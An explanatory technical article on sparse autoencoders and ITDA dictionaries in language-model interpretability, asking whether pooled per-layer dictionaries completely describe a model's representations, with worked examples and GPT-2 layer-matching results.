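# Do pooled per-layer sparse dictionaries completely describe a language model's representations?

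## What is a sparse dictionary, and why is one trained for each layer?

A sparse dictionary is a large collection of directions learned from a language model's internal activity. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates the vector that the model computes for one piece of text at one point in its processing. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, and it is not obvious that the pooled dictionaries completely describe the model's representations.

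### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2, Llama and most other language models, each vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small and fairly ordinary neural network, works on each vector separately.

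Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that after layer $L$ the vector is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector after layer 11 is just the vector after layer 10 plus two more terms, which means that the dictionaries of neighbouring layers have a good deal of the same material to describe.

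An activation is any such vector, for one token at one point in the computation. Researchers usually read activations from one of three places in a layer: the residual stream at the layer's end, the attention output or the MLP output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that residual-stream activations contain everything accumulated so far, while the other two isolate what a single component contributed.

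### Why single neurons are hard to read

Inside an MLP, each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. These neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

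There is even less reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. In principle, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights of every layer to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. In trained models, the coordinates do have some special significance, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Still, there is no good reason to read the residual stream one coordinate at a time, so interpretability researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

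The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, so there are more directions to find than dimensions, and the directions overlap a little. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, but this rarely happens if features are rarely active.

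*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network represented the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

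This demonstration used toy networks, and its authors said it was very unclear how far it generalizes to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample. If two features stored along two perpendicular axes are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features, although their directions remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues found another counterexample, in which a model with a single on/off neuron must predict the next token from four equally likely, mutually exclusive features. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. Superposition is best treated as a working assumption behind sparse dictionaries, with good support in toy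 models and only indirect support in large ones.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store many features in few dimensions, and only a few are active at a time, then the task is to find a large set of directions such that every activation is close to a sum of a few of them. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, an encoder computes $M$ coefficients, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of $x$:

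$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weight matrices, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constant offsets. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an atom, and together the atoms form the dictionary. Papers on SAEs tend to call an atom a latent or a feature, and the second term is easily confused with the features of the model. The dictionary size is $M$, which papers often report as an expansion factor, $M$ divided by $n$. The sparse code of an activation is the short list of atoms with nonzero coefficients, together with those coefficients. The sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average length of that list. The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$.

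Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes long codes, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero, and took $S$ to be the sum of the coefficients. This penalty reduces the number of active coefficients, but it also shrinks the ones that stay active. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the $K$ largest coefficients, and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each atom and set coefficients below it to zero, so one token can have a longer code than another.

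A case with two dimensions and three atoms is small enough to do by hand. Shi and colleagues use this geometry, three directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

In this example, which leaves out the offsets, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom and sets negative results to zero. For the activation $(2.1,\ 0.1)$, the dot products are 2.10, −0.96 and −1.14, so the code has only one nonzero entry, 2.1 for atom 1. The decoder returns $(2.1,\ 0)$, and the reconstruction error of $(0,\ 0.1)$ accounts for about 0.2% of the activation's squared length.

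Suppose that two features are active together, with 2 units along $d_1$ and 1 unit along $d_2$. The activation is $(1.5,\ 0.87)$, and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code contains only 1.5 of atom 1. Atom 2 is missing because its overlap with atom 1 reduced its dot product to zero, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. If all three features are active in equal amounts, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that activation from one with no features. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for much smaller overlaps, and real encoders learn weights and offsets that suppress some of the interference. Even so, an atom's absence from a code does not prove that its feature is inactive.

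Instead of using a single pass through an encoder, stronger procedures search for the best code for each activation separately. Bricken and colleagues chose the single pass partly because it can handle very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations) and partly because they worried that a stronger search might extract features that the model itself cannot use. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms for the same layer of 512 neurons. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, and nothing in the loss gives the true number of features. The loss favors short codes and accurate reconstruction. It does not directly favor recovering the model's own features, which Lamsiyah and colleagues treat as a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

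### One dictionary per layer

These equations don't tie a dictionary to one layer. In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to all the residual-stream layers of a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites this approach as close to its own, but its SAEs were trained on the activations of individual layers, as in most later work.

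Dictionaries are trained separately for each layer largely for practical reasons. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained both separate and joint dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They report that a joint dictionary, whose atoms span several layers, needs decoder weights for every pair of layers, so its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Doubling the layers therefore roughly quadruples the parameters of a joint dictionary but only doubles the total for separate ones. Separate dictionaries are also easier to train in parallel. Another difficulty is that the typical length of an activation can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the layers with the longest vectors would dominate a joint squared-error loss. This is easier to fix than the growth in parameters, and McDougall and colleagues do so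 by rescaling each layer first.

A dictionary for one layer is also convenient for changing a model's behaviour, because people do this by adding a direction to the residual stream at a particular layer, and the direction has to be meaningful at that layer. But such a dictionary captures a feature only as it appears at that layer, and training each layer independently can give an incomplete picture when the model spreads a feature over several layers.

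For some time the largest dictionaries covered only one layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and up to 16 million for a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. Its own suite uses smaller dictionaries but covers all 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has four dictionaries in each of two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 atoms, or 8 and 32 times the width of the residual stream. Of the 256 dictionaries in total, 192 are SAEs and 64 are transcoders, a close relative that predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its own input. Pooling only the smaller residual-stream dictionaries would give about a million atoms, and pooling the whole suite would give about 21 million.

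Newer suites go further. McDougall and colleagues cover all three sites at every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025), which released the suite in December 2025, reports that producing it required storing roughly 110 petabytes of data. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers only the residual stream, but includes every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It has two dictionaries per layer, for a total of 544.

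| Suite | Layers | Sites | Atoms per dictionary | Active atoms per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues | All 32 of Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; also transcoders | 32K and 128K | About 50 |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues | All, in five Gemma 3 sizes | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; also transcoders | 16K and 256K | Targets of 10 and 100 |
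| *Qwen-Scope* | All, in seven models with 24 to 64 layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | 50 or 100 |

The Gemma figures are for the full set of layers. At four depths in each model, the suite also includes dictionaries of other sizes, with up to a million atoms for the residual stream, and some dictionaries trained on those four layers jointly.

Training a per-layer suite no longer requires a large laboratory. *gemma-loupe*, released by an individual, has a dictionary of 49,152 atoms for each of the 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, trained on computer code, has a dictionary of 40,960 atoms for each of its model's 64 layers. A dictionary can also be built without an autoencoder. In an ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations) dictionary, the atoms are actual activations, each labelled with the prompt and token that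 produced it.

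## What would make a description of a model's representations complete?

"Complete" can mean at least five things here, and a dictionary can be complete in one sense while being badly incomplete in another.

| Sense | What a complete description provides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A sparse code that rebuilds any activation | Fraction of variance explained |
| Behaviour | Rebuilt activations that can replace the originals without changing the model's output | Cross-entropy loss score |
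| Feature coverage | An atom for every feature | Compare each known feature with its nearest atom |
| Uniqueness | The same atoms from every training run | Train again from a different random start and match the atoms |
| Links between layers | An account of how atoms at one layer give rise to atoms at the next | Predict the next layer's code, then change an atom and check the effect |

### Rebuilding the activations

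The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many tokens. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the average squared reconstruction error is 10, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, report that each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 active atoms per token on average.

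Pooling makes little difference to completeness in this sense. The pooled dictionary contains every layer's dictionary, so its best code for an activation from any layer is at least as good as the best code of the same length using only that layer's atoms. If each layer's dictionary reconstructs its own layer well, the pooled dictionary therefore reconstructs all the layers well.

### Preserving the model's behaviour

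Variance explained weights errors in every direction equally, although errors in some directions affect the model's output far more than errors in others. Suppose that activations have a variance of 99 along a direction with no effect on the output, and a variance of 1 along a direction that determines it. A dictionary that reproduces only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but ruins the model's predictions.

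Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt activations back into the model, let it finish its computation and measure how well it predicts the next token. The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, turn it into a cross-entropy loss score:

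$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss with rebuilt activations, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the same quantity differently and calls it "loss recovered". A dictionary that always returns zero gets 0%, and one that rebuilds its inputs perfectly gets 100%.

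Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with rebuilt activations is 3.4, and the loss with zeros is 11.0. The score is (3.4 − 11.0)/(3.0 − 11.0) = 7.6/8.0 = 0.95, even though a rise of 0.4 in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by about a third. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. At a site where zeroing raised the loss only to 5.0, the same rise of 0.4 would give a score of 0.8. Zeroing the residual stream removes far more than zeroing an MLP output, so scores from the two sites are not comparable.

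The same name can also refer to different measures. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the "cross-entropy loss score" as the rise in loss from reconstruction divided by the rise from zeroing, so lower is better. The example above would score 0.05 under that definition.

The natural version of this test for a whole model replaces the activations at every layer at once. Dictionaries that score well one layer at a time can still do badly together, because each one after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have distorted.

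### An atom for every feature

Both measures are still standard, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports both for its new way of training SAEs. But neither depends on whether the atoms match anything the model represents. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging them.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active atom per code. If the atoms fill the space densely enough, every activation has an atom that matches it. Reconstruction is then perfect and the model's behaviour is preserved, but the code only identifies the activation without describing it. An ITDA dictionary, whose atoms are actual activations, would approach this limit if it grew to include every activation from the text used to build it.

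Training favours descriptions that use few atoms, so even a finite dictionary can learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two atoms in a six-atom dictionary with one atom for each colour and each shape, but only one in a nine-atom dictionary with an atom for each combination. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger one, which has no atom for blue. They therefore require a canonical set of units to be unique, to include all the necessary features, and to consist of atomic units, which don't break down into smaller ones.

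Testing coverage directly requires a list of the true features, which in practice means using synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 active features from a set of 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active at a time. For each true feature, they measured its cosine similarity to the nearest atom, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

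When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of these three types, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the features. The features were therefore recoverable, and a variance score of 0.67 was not enough to tell that the other three types had missed them.

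The second experiment made some features much rarer than others, as researchers find in real models. Frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency. By a rough estimate, the rarer half of these features account for less than 1% of the total, so a dictionary could miss all of them and still score almost as well.

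These features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real model, so the percentages don't carry over. In the same paper, the researchers also tested SAEs on real activations from the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They gave one SAE random atoms and forced each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for an SAE that trained freely. This result is somewhat less damaging than it sounds, because training could still determine up to 36% of each atom's squared length. With the atoms completely fixed, the figure fell to 58%. Still, when atoms tied to random directions reach 79%, it is hard to treat 85% as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

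Full coverage also does not guarantee good reconstruction. In the earlier example with three atoms in two dimensions, every atom matched its feature exactly, but the encoder missed an active feature.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so the available tests of coverage are partial. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* checks for particular features that its authors had reason to expect. Leask and colleagues add atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. Such tests can prove a dictionary incomplete but not complete, since the larger dictionary may also have gaps.

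### A unique list, and the links between layers

If two training runs on the same activations produce different atoms, at least some of those atoms depend on the run as well as the model. This can be tested by repeating the training and matching atoms across runs, and *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) proposes a standard score for the agreement. The score doesn't measure coverage, because two runs could produce identical dictionaries that lack the same rare features, or dictionaries that both contain every feature but differ in their surplus atoms. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, includes a measure that bears on this surplus. It is the number of distinct true features that are the best match for at least one atom, divided by the number of atoms.

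The atoms in per-layer dictionaries don't describe the links between layers. Suppose the dictionaries for layers 5 and 6 both pass every test so far. Together they describe a token's activation before and after layer 6, but not how layer 6 turns one into the other, or whether similar atoms in the two dictionaries stand for the same feature. With a description of these links, someone could predict a token's code at layer 6 from the layer 5 codes of that token and the earlier tokens that attention draws on. They could also predict how the layer 6 code changes when a researcher changes one coefficient in the layer 5 code. This second test is stricter because two atoms can occur together without either affecting the other.

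### Why information content is too weak a standard

Containing all the information in the activations is not enough on its own to make a description complete. The input text meets this criterion, because anyone with the text and the weights can run the model and compute every activation at every layer. But a copy of the prompt does not explain what the model represents.

The reverse also holds. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights can easily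 be constructed that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of being in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text in practice. Their algorithm takes the activations at one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one produces a matching activation. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also tolerates errors in the activations if they are less than half the distance between the closest candidates.

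By the information standard, the activations at any single layer therefore completely describe those at every other layer, because we can recover the text from them and run the model on it. There would be no reason to build dictionaries for the other layers, let alone pool them.

Researchers met the same problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that activations contain exactly as much information about such a property as the original sentence, under the mild assumption that every activation is distinct. Processing can't add information, and this assumption ensures that none is lost. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. A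 follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), offers a measure of information that depends on how much data is available to learn from. By this measure, processing can increase the amount of usable information.

The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but writing it as 83 × 97 makes them explicit. A sparse dictionary is useful if it does something similar for an activation, so that a person can read off the active features without rediscovering the model's computation. This is why coverage, uniqueness and links between layers matter even when no information is missing.

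### What a "universal description" could mean

The claim that pooled dictionaries might be complete comes from the ITDA paper, which uses the word "universal" instead. Leask and colleagues write that the dictionaries they trained at individual layers formed "universal descriptions of the representation space at that layer". They then briefly test, on GPT-2 small and medium, whether the union of these dictionaries is a universal description for the entire model. They don't define "universal description" in either passage.

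They credit the idea to Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), but *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* uses "universal" to mean that features recur in different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues looked for such features by comparing SAEs from pairs of related models. They expected only parts of the feature spaces to match, and they took their results as support for that view. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in another sense, for one dictionary trained to rebuild the activations of several models.

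Reconstruction is the most literal reading of the ITDA phrase. It also fits how an ITDA dictionary grows, by adding activations that the existing atoms reconstruct poorly. If "description" includes whatever the model uses to make its predictions, the relevant sense is behaviour. The paper measures this, but for dictionaries at individual layers. On the most ambitious reading, the pool would contain every feature at every layer. The kind of evidence Lan and colleagues use can't establish that, because comparing two dictionaries can't reveal a feature missing from both.

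Uniqueness is the sense of completeness closest to both Lan and colleagues' claim and the GPT-2 test. Features that appear in separately trained models are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, and the GPT-2 test measures how much the pooled dictionaries of different models overlap. A universal description could in principle include links between layers, but the union of several sets of atoms does not.

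## How were pooled dictionaries tested on GPT-2, and what came out?

The GPT-2 test compares pooled dictionaries by the labels on their atoms and ignores the vectors, so it depends on which activations end up in an ITDA dictionary. ITDA uses matching pursuit to find a sparse code for an activation, and adds the activation to the dictionary if that code is too inaccurate. In the ITDA paper (ICML 2025), Leask and colleagues first used these dictionaries to match the layers of different GPT-2 models, then pooled the dictionaries to compare whole models.

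### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit dates from a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang. It builds a code one atom at a time, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes it as greedy, because each step picks the atom that best explains whatever the earlier steps left over. Call the leftover part the remainder, $r$. It starts as the whole activation, $r_0 = x$, and every atom $d_j$ has length 1. Step $t$ is then

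$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, |r_{t-1} \cdot d_j|, \qquad c_t = r_{t-1} \cdot d_{j_t}, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - c_t\, d_{j_t}.$$

Each step takes the dot product of the remainder with every atom, chooses the atom whose dot product $c_t$ is largest in absolute value, and subtracts $c_t$ times that atom from the remainder. This lowers the squared error by $c_t^2$, because the new remainder is perpendicular to the atom just subtracted. After a preset number of steps, the chosen atoms and their coefficients form the sparse code, and the final remainder is the reconstruction error.

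Suppose the dictionary has two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 1). The dot products are 1 and 1.4, so the second atom is selected first.

| Step | Atom chosen | Coefficient added | Remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.04 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.16 | (0, −0.12) | 0.0144 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.096 | (0.058, −0.043) | 0.0052 |

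An exact code uses 0.25 of the first atom and 1.25 of the second. Matching pursuit doesn't find this code in two steps because its first step uses too much of the second atom. Later steps correct for this and get closer each time, but they never reach the code exactly. Choosing atoms greedily takes little compute, but it can miss the best code of a given length.

Matching pursuit is a stronger search procedure than the single-pass encoder that SAEs use instead. It needs no training once the atoms are in place. It can also produce negative coefficients, which the usual SAE encoders cannot. Large negative coefficients seem to be very rare in practice. Leask and colleagues found that they made up 0.000743% of coefficients, or about one in 135,000, in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B.

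### How the dictionary grows

An ITDA dictionary collects its atoms from the data, whereas an SAE learns them by gradually adjusting them. The ITDA procedure works through activations from a set of prompts, reconstructs each one by matching pursuit with the atoms already in the dictionary, and measures the error. If the error exceeds a threshold, the procedure adds the activation as a new atom, scaled to length 1 and labelled with its prompt and token position.

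With one step of matching pursuit, the activation (1, 1) had a squared error of 0.04, so it is added to the dictionary as the atom (0.71, 0.71) if the threshold is 0.03, but not if it is 0.1. The permitted code length also matters. A second step would have reduced the error to 0.0144, which is below both thresholds, so the activation would not have been added in either case.

The threshold, the code length and the text determine the size of an ITDA dictionary, though the researcher can crop the finished dictionary to a chosen size.

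The order of the text matters too. Suppose the activation (1, 0.9) also comes up, the threshold is 0.03 and one step is allowed. With only the two original atoms, its squared error is about 0.07, so it would join the dictionary. But if (1, 1) has already joined, the error for (1, 0.9) drops below 0.01 and it stays out. In the reverse order, (1, 0.9) joins and (1, 1) stays out. The two dictionaries reconstruct activations almost equally well, and their newest atoms point in nearly the same direction but have different labels. Leask and colleagues suspect that data order could be very important for language models, and list it as something to improve.

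Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, tried several changes to the growth rule. They limited how many atoms could join early on, added the reconstruction error as an atom instead of the activation, and pruned the finished dictionary by clustering. None significantly improved accuracy at a given dictionary size.

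### How good are the dictionaries?

The main attraction of ITDA is its training speed. Leask and colleagues describe it as 100 times faster to train than SAEs, with "some performance drawbacks". Their timings for GPT-2 small show a smaller speedup of 15 to 60 times, with each ITDA dictionary taking an average of 8 minutes and an SAE taking two to eight hours on comparable hardware. This still makes a large difference to anyone who needs a dictionary for every layer of several models. The 12 dictionaries for one GPT-2 small take about an hour and a half to train, while the same number of SAEs would take between one and four days.

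Leask and colleagues used SAEBench to compare how well ITDA dictionaries and SAEs reconstruct activations in three language models, after cropping the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size. On two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs and worse than TopK SAEs. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the SAEs. The comparison did not include GPT-2, so it is only indirect evidence about the dictionaries in the pooled test.

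The SAEs had trained on hundreds of millions of tokens and the ITDA dictionaries on only 1.2 million. But the ITDA dictionaries had already reached their best performance by then, so training on more text would probably not have brought them level with the SAEs. The paper suggests using the training resources saved to build much larger ITDA dictionaries, which could match SAEs on reconstruction, but it acknowledges that dictionary size affects interpretability.

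ITDA's poor results on Gemma 2 2B probably come from its atoms rather than from matching pursuit. Each atom is an activation taken straight from the data, which is usually a mixture of many features, while an SAE can adjust its atoms until they are useful in many different mixtures. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that on this same model, SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder reconstruct activations better than SAEs with ordinary encoders. That didn't make them better tools for interpretation, since they did worse than the ordinary ones at sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of atoms is enough to detect a known concept.

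Results on an image generator were more favourable to ITDA. Shabalin and colleagues applied both methods to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, using gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, to find the codes. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs. The two scored about equally on an automated test of interpretability, but manual inspection showed that ITDA atoms mostly responded to general attributes such as colours and textures, while SAE atoms mostly responded to concrete things such as hats and faces. It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's residual stream lies in a few dozen directions, which the researchers think would be unusual in a text model. Without special normalization, more than 99% of their SAEs' atoms were almost never active.

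### Comparing dictionaries by their labels

Activations have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, so we can't take a dot product to check whether an atom from one model points the same way as an atom from the other. Two separately trained instances of GPT-2 small have activations of the same length, but their coordinates needn't correspond, because each training run can arrange its features in different directions. The usual remedy is to learn a map from one model's space to the other's.

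Labels avoid the problem. "Token 5 of prompt 312" refers to the same piece of text whichever model reads it, provided that both models read the same prompts and split them into the same tokens, as GPT-2 small and medium do. Each dictionary then becomes a set of labels, and Leask and colleagues measure the similarity of two dictionaries $D_0$ and $D_1$ by their Jaccard similarity:

$$S = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}$$

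The numerator counts the labels that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts all the distinct labels across the two sets. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. If one dictionary has the labels {a, b, c, d} and the other has {b, c, d, e}, they share three of five distinct labels, so the similarity is 0.6, even though three-quarters of each dictionary's labels also appear in the other.

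A shared label means both dictionaries reconstructed the activation at that position badly. This is evidence that the two models have similar gaps in similar places, but it doesn't directly show that the two activations represent the same thing.

A label also doesn't reliably describe what its atom responds to. Leask and colleagues built a dictionary of 17,939 atoms for layer 40 of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and described three atoms that they say they cherry-picked. One comes from the word "surprising" and responds most strongly to words that express surprise, so its label is a good guide. Another comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help and responds most strongly to offers of help with homework, which a reader couldn't guess from the token alone.

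Whole codes are similarly mixed. For example, the code for the last word of "Renal artery aneurysms represent a rare clinical" uses up to 40 atoms. The atom with the largest coefficient, 5.07, comes from a report on two clinical cases of implant surgery. Another, with a coefficient of 0.85, comes from a sentence about a LEGO set. The paper has no benchmark scores for this model because collecting enough activations to run SAEBench on it would have taken too many resources.

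### Matching layers across models

Jaccard similarity was first used to compare single layers. If two models differ only in their random starting weights, layer 6 of one should resemble the other's layer 6 more than its layer 5 or 7. A good similarity measure should detect this. The test takes each layer of one model, finds the most similar layer in the other, and counts how often the layer numbers match. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a benchmark for similarity measures.

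Identifying the right layer is hard because neighbouring layers share much of their content. A random guess would be right about 8% of the time in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and about 4% in GPT-2 medium, which has 24.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained five models of each size from different random seeds while developing Mistral, a software package for training language models (unrelated to the French company). According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, all ten trained on the same collection of web pages, OpenWebText, so a difference between the two sizes in the pooled test can't come from different training text.

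Leask and colleagues compared ITDA with three established measures and a simple baseline. SVCCA and linear CKA compare two sets of activations while allowing for rotations between them. The relative method describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference points.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| ITDA, Jaccard similarity | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
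| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear regression (baseline) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

ITDA did best on both model sizes, but its lead over relative representations on GPT-2 small is too narrow to mean much. Five models give 20 ordered pairs, and with 12 layers each that makes 240 possible correct matches, so a difference of 0.01 is only two or three matches. On GPT-2 medium there are 480, and the difference of 0.11 is about 53 matches. The matches aren't independent, because they all draw on the same five models, but the gap on GPT-2 medium is still large enough to take seriously.

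These counts leave out comparisons of a model with itself. The paper's formula for the score, as written, includes them, which would give any measure that recognizes identical activations a score of at least 0.2. The linear regression baseline scored below 0.2 on both sizes, so the reported scores probably leave out these comparisons too.

The result shows that the choice of labels depends on depth consistently across training runs, because a random or purely text-driven choice could not have matched the layers so well. But the test only uses the ranking of the similarities. If the right layer always scored 0.30 and every other layer 0.29, the accuracy would be perfect, even though the dictionaries had less than half their labels in common. An accuracy of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that dictionaries for the same layer are 88% alike, or show how much of the layer either dictionary describes.

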